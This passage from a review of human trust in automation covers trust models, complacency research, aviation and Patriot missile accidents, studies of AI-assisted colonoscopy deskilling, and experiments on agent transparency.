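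Raeth and Reising extended the equation to fighter pilots by adding danger, a longer memory and a code for total failure. Lee and Moray had tried lengthening the memory by adding earlier trials, but this did not improve the fit. Raeth and Reising acknowledge that no experimental data support their code for total failure. Their simulated pilots lose more trust after a second failure than after a first, but this result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about real pilots.

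### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator can trust an automatic controller and still prefer manual control if she thinks she would do the job better. For his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) therefore had operators rate both their trust in the controller and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

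A time-series model based on the two ratings and a fixed bias for each person accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. These percentages measure how well the model explains reliance and do not measure the accuracy of the equation for trust. Part of the fit came from the individual biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the model merely fitted peculiarities of one data set.

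Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's mistakes reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not. In another experiment they describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. People may therefore use a machine less because they have become more confident in themselves, with or without good reason, even if their trust in the machine has not changed.

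Most participants in these studies operated simulated equipment, often after training. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) compared young adults, older adults and people in the military. They warn that earlier findings may not carry over to consumer technology.

### Thresholds and the trap of not looking

Trust can change gradually, but an operator often has to choose between automatic and manual control. A small change in trust may therefore have no effect on reliance or reverse it, depending on how close the operator's trust is to their self-confidence.

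Ji Gao and John Lee (2006) built this comparison into a mathematical model in which preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two operators both rate their self-confidence at 6. After a fault, one operator's trust is 6.2 and the other's is 5.8. The automation now merits a trust of 9. Each trial in which an operator uses it closes 30% of the gap between her trust and 9.

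People who stop relying on a machine may stop learning about it. For example, an operator whose trust starts at 6.2 leaves the automation on, and her trust rises to 7.0, then 7.6, then 8.0. Another operator, whose trust starts at 5.8, switches to manual control and sees nothing of the automation's good performance, so her trust stays at 5.8. The two hardly differed at the start but now differ by more than two points, and the second has no reason to switch back.

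Whether people can learn that a machine they distrust has improved depends on the kind of machine. A forecaster who ignores a gauge can still see its reading and notice that it has started to agree with the others, but an operator who takes over a pump cannot see how well the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust did not recover fully in the pasteurisation plant. However, operators sometimes accept worse production for a while to find out how a controller behaves, and in the last experiment in Lee's dissertation they checked untrusted automation more often than trusted automation.

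High trust can also reinforce itself. People check a machine less as they come to trust it, so they may miss its occasional faults and trust it even more. Researchers study this effect in experiments on complacency.

Lee and See report that people trust and rely on automation less if it starts out unreliable and then improves, while trust holds up better if the automation starts out reliable and gets worse. Some studies found that trust falls rapidly below a certain level of reliability, but their estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. That range is too wide for designers to use as a target, particularly since the consequences and predictability of errors also affect trust.

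Most studies last only hours or days, which may be too short to show where trust ends up. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee question the usual assumption that team members' trust converges over time. On a long space mission, small disturbances might instead cause trust to settle at quite different levels.

### Counting successes and failures

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang (2021) model trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine its shape. One, α, grows each time the machine succeeds, and the other, β, grows each time it fails. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β). A failure can add more to β than a success adds to α, which reflects the finding that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones.

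In an invented example, a user's success total is 8 and her failure total, β, is 2, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. The machine then fails once. This failure has a weight of 3, so β rises to 5 and trust falls to 8/13, about 0.62. If each success has a weight of 1, restoring trust to 0.80 takes twelve successes in a row, since (8 + 12)/(13 + 12) = 0.80.

A longer history makes trust more stable. If the user had started with 80 and 20 instead of 8 and 2, the same failure would have lowered her trust only to 0.78, though full recovery would still take twelve successes.

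The next table compares this example with the earlier one from the juice plant.

| Successes or good trials since the failure | Loss regained in Lee and Moray's equation | Loss regained in the Beta example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 15% |
| 4 | 96% | 49% |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 100% |

The equation's coefficients come from measured ratings, so its fast recovery is closer to what people did in that experiment. But each trial was a whole run of the plant, in which the operator could see a lot, while a success in the Beta model can be one correct answer. The weights in the example are also arbitrary. Guo and Yang fit their weights to each person's ratings, and their model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's on data from an earlier experiment.

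The models differ on whether the order of events matters. Lee and Moray's equation gives recent events the most weight, while in the Beta model order doesn't affect the final level of trust, because α and β are running totals. Neither fits the finding that a bad start can depress trust long after the machine has improved. This could happen because people who avoid the machine see fewer of its successes, but a modeller would then have to count only the successes that the person sees.

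Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability stays constant, each outcome is simply good or bad, and the person learns the outcome immediately. They also acknowledge that each participant in the data had 100 interactions in a fairly short time.

### Perceived and actual speed

People can use a machine for hours without learning the outcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed this in a trial with 16 experienced programmers in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

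Before the trial, participants expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks had in fact taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The trial measured people's beliefs about performance, which are one basis for trust, but not trust itself. A programmer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI, so she has to guess, and waiting for a machine may feel easier than typing. If she updates her trust after every task that feels fast, a model can describe her trust accurately even though her trust has little to do with the machine's actual effect on her speed.

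The slowdown finding is now out of date because it concerned the tools of early 2025. METR started a second study that August and reported in February 2026 that tasks now seemed to take less time with AI, an estimated 18% less for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the estimates of time saved were probably too low, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks from the study that they might have had to do without it. This reliance on AI also makes perceptions harder to correct, because programmers who always use AI have no recent unaided work to compare it with, much as operators who always work by hand have no recent experience of the automation.

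### Novelty, causes and changing goals

A long record of success is good evidence only about cases like those in the record. If river software has predicted 99 ordinary floods correctly and missed one, the Beta model might put a forecaster's trust at about 0.97 with the weights above. She would be right to trust it much less when a dam breaks. A modeller could keep separate counts for rain, snowmelt and dam failures, but the count for dam failures would start at zero, and someone would have to recognise the new situation to use that count.

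The models also treat errors of the same size alike, whatever caused them. A programming error could affect every prediction, while silt in one gauge is little reason to doubt the rest of the software. Experiments suggest that the explanation matters. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite a finding that people lose more trust when a machine fails at an easy task than at a hard one. That is reasonable if failing at an easy task suggests a deeper problem, but it can mislead people when a task that is easy for them is hard for the machine.

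Changing goals are the hardest thing to include when measuring trust. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI system recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures his head. His trust in the system's answer was perfectly calibrated, since the path was the shorter one, but nobody had asked the separate question of whether he should look for the shortest path, find shelter or turn back.

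Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits problems where the goals and options are settled and someone can determine the right answer. In other problems, such as the one the emergency manager faced in the flooded valley, people form their preferences as they go. The AI system may influence those preferences, so the standard for judging it can change. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help people work out their goals and choose how to decide. They concede that a decision that ends in a head injury is hard to call good, however sound the process was.

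Their criticism applies less to the parts of such problems that have right answers. The manager still needs to know whether the software is right about the bridge, and calibrated trust helps with that even if it can't help her decide what to aim for.

### Calibrating trust during use

Some researchers now try to detect poorly calibrated trust while a person is working, so that the software can respond. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for its own trustworthiness and one for the user's trust. When the gap between them exceeds a threshold, the chatbot shows a warning and can change how it answers. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. Hidden observers introduced flaws into some answers and recorded them, which lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score.

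The machine's score fell 25 times, and the user's score did not change after 16 of those falls. The standard warning to check the output carefully also had little visible effect. When it appeared on its own because a user seemed to trust too much, the user's score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Corrections of the chatbot's errors narrowed the gap between the two scores in all six cases of apparent overtrust, but partly by definition, since every correction raised the machine's score.

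The user's score doesn't establish that people ignore most errors, because about 85% of its weight came from whether the person accepted the answer and only about 15% from ratings. If a user noticed a flaw and lowered her opinion of the chatbot but still accepted the answer, her score would barely change. The machine's score was also flawed. It depended on the observers' judgement, and it started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general knowledge test, so the software classified every participant as trusting too little before the work began.

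The participants made finer distinctions than the scores could represent. They tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but not inaccurate answers to questions that had a correct one, and one participant said that misused legal terms destroyed trust in professional work. Ding and colleagues want the next version to compare the evidence behind the two scores rather than just subtract one from the other.

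## How people notice automation failures and adapt to them

A flight crew may have only seconds to correct a mistake, while a person who overlooks a flaw in a chatbot's answer can often correct it later. In September 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 was climbing away from St. Louis when a valve in an engine's starter stuck open, causing a cockpit light to come on. According to Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, the pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not consult its checklist. Moments later the engine fire alert sounded, apparently surprising the first officer, who had not expected a stuck valve to lead to a fire. The crew interrupted the fire checklist several times, for instance to tell the flight attendants that they were turning back, and were slow to cut off fuel to the burning engine.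 US investigators concluded that this delay contributed to the hydraulic and electrical failures that followed.

The pilots saw the light, but recovering from a fault takes more than seeing a cue. Trust can help or harm at each step.

| Step | How trust can help | How trust can harm |
|---|---|---|
| A cue appears | Operators leave an alarm on because they find it useful | Operators who distrust an alarm switch it off, so there is no cue |
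| Somebody looks | Trust in a sound system frees attention for a doubtful one | Somebody who trusts a system too much rarely looks at it |
| The person reads the cue as an anomaly | Somebody who knows what to expect from the machine notices a departure from it | The person explains the cue away because the machine is "always right" |
| The person reframes the situation | Instruments that deserve trust provide anchors for a new explanation | Distrust spreads from one instrument to all of them and leaves no anchors |
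| The person takes control | Trust in the remaining automation lets the person hand over other tasks | Overtrust delays the takeover, and distrust leads people to take over from automation that works |
| The person repairs the plan | Trust in colleagues adds options | The new plan depends on help that will not come |

### Watching a machine that nearly always works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on the second step. Across two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

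For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected about 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

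The participants could spot the failures, but many missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. The automated routine whose reliability changed may have kept people alert because they could never settle on how much checking it needed. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which makes it far less reliable than most cockpit equipment. The experiment is good evidence that people detect fewer failures when an automated system's reliability is constant, but it cannot show how often airline pilots miss failures that occur once in several years.

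*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this and later research and explains complacency in terms of attention. People busy with manual tasks shift attention away from the automated one. If nothing goes wrong, they learn that they can safely check it less, and they do. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not stop it. The review links complacency to automation bias, in which people fail to act because a decision aid did not alert them, or follow its wrong advice.

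People can also look straight at a wrong reading without taking it in. In a later experiment, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing them, but the participants still missed failures.

Dekker and Hollnagel object that complacency is just another name for the failure to monitor. Researchers can partly answer this objection by recording where people look and which readings they call up before any failure occurs, then testing whether those who look less miss more failures.

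### When less checking is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events.

A simple model illustrates the argument. Suppose each check of a machine costs an operator c in lost attention to other work, the machine fails f times an hour, and a fault costs L for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the operator checks every T hours, a fault lasts T/2 hours on average before the next check, so the total cost per hour is

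c/T + fLT/2

and the cheapest interval between checks is

T = √(2c/(fL)).

Suppose each check carries a loss of 1 unit (c = 1) and an unnoticed fault carries a loss of 200 units an hour (L = 200). The best interval between checks is then one hour for a machine that fails once in 100 hours, and about 3.2 hours for one that fails once in 1,000 hours. An average fault on the more reliable machine goes unnoticed for about 95 minutes instead of 30, but the total loss from checks and faults falls from 2 units an hour to about 0.6. An investigator who sees only the 95 minutes might call the operator complacent, even though checking more often would have increased the total loss.

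Operators can also miss signals even when they use their time well. If a warning stays on the screen for ten seconds and an operator makes the best use of their time by looking every 30 seconds, they will catch only a third of the warnings.

To establish complacency, a researcher needs a record of how often people check the automation and an independent standard for how often they should. People who check less often than the standard are complacent, while those who check more often are so sceptical that they waste effort. Varying the stakes would also help. If failures become more serious and people still check no more than before, it is harder to argue that they are weighing the consequences sensibly.

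*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies such a standard to a flight simulation in which one task is automated. Unlike in the simple formula above, the best pattern of looking in this model did not depend on the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they improved over time. Growing complacency would have made them less efficient, so this result casts doubt on complacency as the reason for their poor detection.

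In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a simulated process to control and an automatic aid that diagnosed its faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many the participants skipped. Participants generally checked too little. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked more than those who had not, but still didn't check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

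This is stronger evidence of complacency than missed failures alone, and it supports including failures in training. However, checking every relevant reading is a demanding standard. If the aid is almost always right and each check takes time, a sensible person might skip some readings. Showing that people checked too little, and not just that they skipped some checks, would require weighing the time checks take against the harm from missed failures.

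### Automation surprise and taking over

Even people who notice a deviation may not understand it. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for automation behavior that operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. David Woods, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, told a pilots' forum that automation adds "a layer of apparent simplicity" over parts that increasingly depend on each other (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Top-Level Automation*). Everything seems to run smoothly until several things go wrong in succession.

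Some surprises are fairly easy to handle. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 12 airline crews flew a Boeing 747 whose autopilot stopped following the selected heading just after they had abandoned a landing. Three crews had already switched off the autopilot, and the others discovered the fault relatively quickly. Crews differed in whether they used the autopilot afterwards. One crew that had not experienced the fault switched it back on to reduce their workload during the second approach, then checked how it performed. Two crews that had experienced the fault never reconsidered using the autopilot, probably because of the fault.

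The crews left the faulty autopilot off even though they were by then also dealing with engines damaged by a bird strike and could have used some help. Their choice is understandable, particularly when there is no time to test the autopilot. A crew with more specific trust might have asked whether another autopilot function still worked. The experiment did not measure trust, and two crews are too few to establish a pattern.

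People who take over from an automated system after only monitoring it often perform worse than people who have been in control all along, which is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that made recommendations from stored rules. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed this poorer understanding mainly to the change from working through the problem to passively watching the program's solution.

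A higher degree of automation can therefore improve ordinary performance while making failures harder to handle. Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, assign a higher degree to an alarm that identifies a specific danger than to a general master alarm, and a higher degree still to a system that also recommends a response.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined data from 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse after the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions, as Layton and colleagues' flight-planning tool did when it suggested a route.

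The meta-analysis supports a general trade-off but cannot predict how a particular control room will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so they doubt that experimental data can predict human performance in them. When they studied licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, they did not find the expected trade-off. Real operators have procedures, colleagues and years of training that most laboratory participants lack, and any of these could reduce the harm from automation failures.

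### The Patriot shootdowns

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as flying towards the battery. The soldiers checked for a friendly identification signal and received none. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

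On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss lists several causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, many more than Iraq could have used.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.
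- The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a limited picture of the air traffic nearby.
- Training had prepared the crew to recognise generic threats but not false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

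In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of operators to trust its software. The system had to defend against a heavy missile attack, but the sky was instead full of friendly aircraft. The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in an area with 60 Patriot units. With so many chances for error, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

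Trust theory adds to the investigators' findings by explaining why the training was dangerous. The soldiers had been taught to trust the system in general, but they needed trust that was specific to the situation and much lower for an isolated track with no sign of an Iraqi attack. To adjust their trust this way, they would have needed to understand how the computer classified targets, since they had few chances to learn from its errors.

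The theory cannot establish how much the crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the computer. A crew with serious doubts might still have fired, because they could have been killed if they waited. There is much stronger evidence that the Army had organised the work around trust. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, criticised the automation of control functions without enough thought for the operators, as well as training that relied too much on routine drills. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this is abuse of automation leading to misuse.

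### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

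In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings had been inconsistent for only about a minute. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and never identified the stall. They had not practised this procedure or manual flying at high altitude. The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He returned about a minute and a half later, and his colleagues could not explain what was happening.

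The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it aloud. When the measured speed became extremely low, the computers rejected the data they needed for the warning, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could restart the warning. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's inputs, also disappeared and reappeared, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

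After the autopilot disconnected, the crew had to work out which instruments and warnings were still trustworthy. People often cite the accident as an example of too much trust in automation, but that explains little of this stage, because the crew could not rely on an autopilot that was off. Their problem was closer to the "loss of grip" that can follow when a pilot loses one frame without finding another.

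The BEA considered whether the pilot flying thought the aircraft was going too fast, which would explain some of his actions. A pilot who believed this could take the noise of air over the aircraft as confirmation and the stall warning as false. This is plausible, but the pilots did not describe their reasoning in enough detail for anyone to establish it from the recordings. Trust theory raises further questions about how credible the warning was and what effect its stopping and starting had. The BEA's findings about training, displays and actions do not depend on the answers.

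### Repairing the plan

In November 2010, one engine of a Qantas A380 burst soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. Mosier and colleagues describe how the crew spent much of the next 90 minutes responding to alerts about hydraulics, brakes, fuel, electrical power and flight controls. The alerts often called for actions the crew had already completed, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually stopped working through the list and concentrated on what still worked, which gave them a workable plan, and they landed safely.

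Even if all the alerts were accurate, they could be a poor guide to what to do next, because the software could not take the whole situation into account. The crew were therefore right to trust it more as a source of facts than as a planner. They also found new anchors for understanding the aircraft by asking what they could use instead of what had failed.

The simulator study gives some evidence about how better recoveries differ from worse ones. After the bird strike, one engine failed and two others could run only at reduced power. Woltjer and colleagues compared what nine crews did with industry experts' ratings. A crew that evaluated the engines, acted, evaluated the result, acted again and then reviewed the situation carried out 71% of the actions the experts wanted. A crew that discussed the engines at length without determining their condition or acting carried out 29%.

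The better crews kept switching between flying the aircraft, planning the next few minutes and considering where to land. Less successful crews sometimes agreed on a plan but did not carry it out, or noticed something about the engines but did not reconsider the plan. The researchers chose crews from the upper and lower ends of the ratings, which makes contrasts easier to see but can exaggerate the relationship. The ratings also count every expected action equally, although shutting down a failed engine may matter more than saying aloud what has happened.

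### Trust in the rest of the work system

A crew's options depend partly on other people. Pilots need controllers to clear a runway, and the emergency manager in the flooded valley may need buses from another district. Hoffman and colleagues therefore extend the concept of trust from a single machine to the work system. They describe this trust as confidence that units at different levels will adapt when events disrupt their plans.

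Confidence that other units will adapt to help in an emergency differs from confidence that they will do their usual jobs. A manager whose neighbouring district has always sent buses on time for planned exercises still does not know whether it would send them at three in the morning with half its own roads under water. She needs to know whether the district has spare drivers, whether somebody there can change the schedule, and whether its staff would accept some inconvenience to help her.

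Hoffman and colleagues call this last expectation reciprocity. One party gives up something now in the belief that the other will do the same later, so that both end up better off. People who expect little reciprocity act more cautiously and independently. The manager might keep ten buses in reserve even though another valley urgently needs them. This could be sensible for her own district and still leave the region less able to cope.

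Low trust can also show that more resources are needed, if people report it, as with the gauge that several forecasters leave out. If the manager says early that she does not expect the neighbouring buses to arrive, a regional coordinator can find others or change the evacuation zones. In the Tornado case, a battery crew with little confidence in its picture of the airspace had reason to seek a better link to headquarters or tighter limits on firing.

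But unjustified mistrust could send scarce resources to the wrong place. Hoffman and colleagues propose the idea as part of a theory of resilience and do not test it. A researcher could ask units in a disaster exercise to rate their confidence in one another before an unexpected disruption, then compare the ratings with which units responded and check whether low ratings had prompted useful changes.

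### Losing the skill to take over

When automation fails, the final safeguard is often a person who can do its work. Woods told the forum that people are a "hidden source of resilience" in aviation because they keep adapting to events that designers and procedures did not anticipate. But people need practice to do this. Rosenkrans also quotes an audience member who complained that airlines expect pilots to fly manually when automation fails, yet normally require them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

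Woods said he and other researchers recommended in the mid-1990s that pilots practise more unusual situations, including several failures in succession. Initial training was getting easier, while pilots were slower to develop the expertise they would need later.

Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Practising only steering by hand may therefore miss the skills most at risk.

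### The colonoscopy study

There is now evidence from people who used AI in their ordinary medical work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after its introduction.

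| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) per examination hardly changed.

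The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the work changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

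The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. The women carried out about a quarter of the unaided examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall decline. With so few doctors, this difference between women and men could easily be due to chance or to differences between centres.

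The doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI in early 2022 than without it in late 2021, even though AI usually raises detection. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite put the average increase at 8.1 percentage points. The doctors may have searched less carefully on all days, with the AI making up only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study cannot separate these explanations.

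"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI caused the decline. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and continued to work unaided on many days, so it would be surprising if three months were enough for them to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made them less motivated and focused. That would be a change in attention, which doctors might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

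In a letter with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another possibility, "skill reallocation", in which doctors might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this is acceptable if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular periods with AI off and separate monitoring of performance with and without it. The original study did not measure whether doctors had redirected their effort in this way.

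In another letter in the exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may never learn to search systematically if they get used to waiting for the computer's marks. They also note that the detection rate excluded sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that both concerns need clinical trials and describe their findings as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

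A longer study, by contrast, is evidence against a large and inevitable loss of skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve when working without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and an overall improvement could conceal some harm if the doctors would have improved faster without AI.

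Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work through periods with and without AI in different orders. Such a trial would separate the effect of AI from a change in patients if, over the same months, it also included doctors who had not yet used the system. Tracking where doctors look and how long they search would help show whether they had lost a skill or stopped using it. If doctors returned to their old detection rate within a few days after the AI was removed, that would suggest a change in attention, while a slow recovery with practice would be better evidence of lost skill.

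## What a machine should show and explain

To judge how far to rely on a machine, an operator needs to know what it is doing, why, what it predicts will happen next, how certain that prediction is, and where the machine performs badly. A doctor using colonoscopy software, for example, cannot tell from a mark why the software chose that spot or which growths it tends to miss.

Researchers use the word "transparency" for how well an interface lets people understand such things. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army, divide it into three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints behind its plan. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the chance of success and the uncertainty. The model draws on Mica Endsley's account of situation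 awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and project what will happen. It also builds on Lee and See's three bases of trust. The table shows roughly how these correspond, using an invented search drone as an example.

| The operator's question | Basis of trust | Level | What the display could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Purpose | 1 | Searching the east bank for people |
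| Why? | Process | 2 | The east bank flooded first |
| What will happen next? | Process and performance | 3 | Search finished in 20 minutes, with 30% of the battery left |
| How certain is that? | Performance | 3 | Between 15 and 35 minutes, depending on the wind |
| Where does it perform badly? | Performance | Partly 3 | Misses about half of the people under trees |

The last question fits the levels least well, because a weakness such as failing to spot people under trees shows up over many flights, and the levels mostly describe the current one. John Lee proposed in 2012 that displays should also include the history of a machine's purpose, process and performance, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

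Operators don't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Reasons become more important when the operator has information the machine lacks. Schrills and Franke give the example of an algorithm that predicts how much care an emergency patient will need. The staff may know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more help. They can correct the prediction sensibly only if they know that the algorithm did not take language into account.

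### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the three levels on people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with predictions and uncertainty as well. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report, made the recommendation wrong.

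Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, and participants did not take longer or report more workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of several such projects, reports that participants were also best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate display of uncertainty. Performance was again best with the most information, but people took longer to respond.

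*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A recommender advised them and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed little more than how the recommender weighted these three factors. For the other half, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the recommender had considered and how they affected each plan. With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the recommender more.

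In earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues with similar tasks, fuller displays helped people tell good advice from bad, but also made them more inclined to agree. The gains came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are right, and an operator accepts 60 of these and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. There are only two plans, so she chooses correctly whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, and she makes 70 good choices in all. With a new display, she accepts 69 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and makes 76 good choices, but she also follows three more wrong recommendations than before. If following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, the old display may have been safer.

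Designers could let operators choose how much information the machine shows them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found that people who could choose were no more accurate than people shown a fixed amount.

### Higher trust, better calibration and better performance

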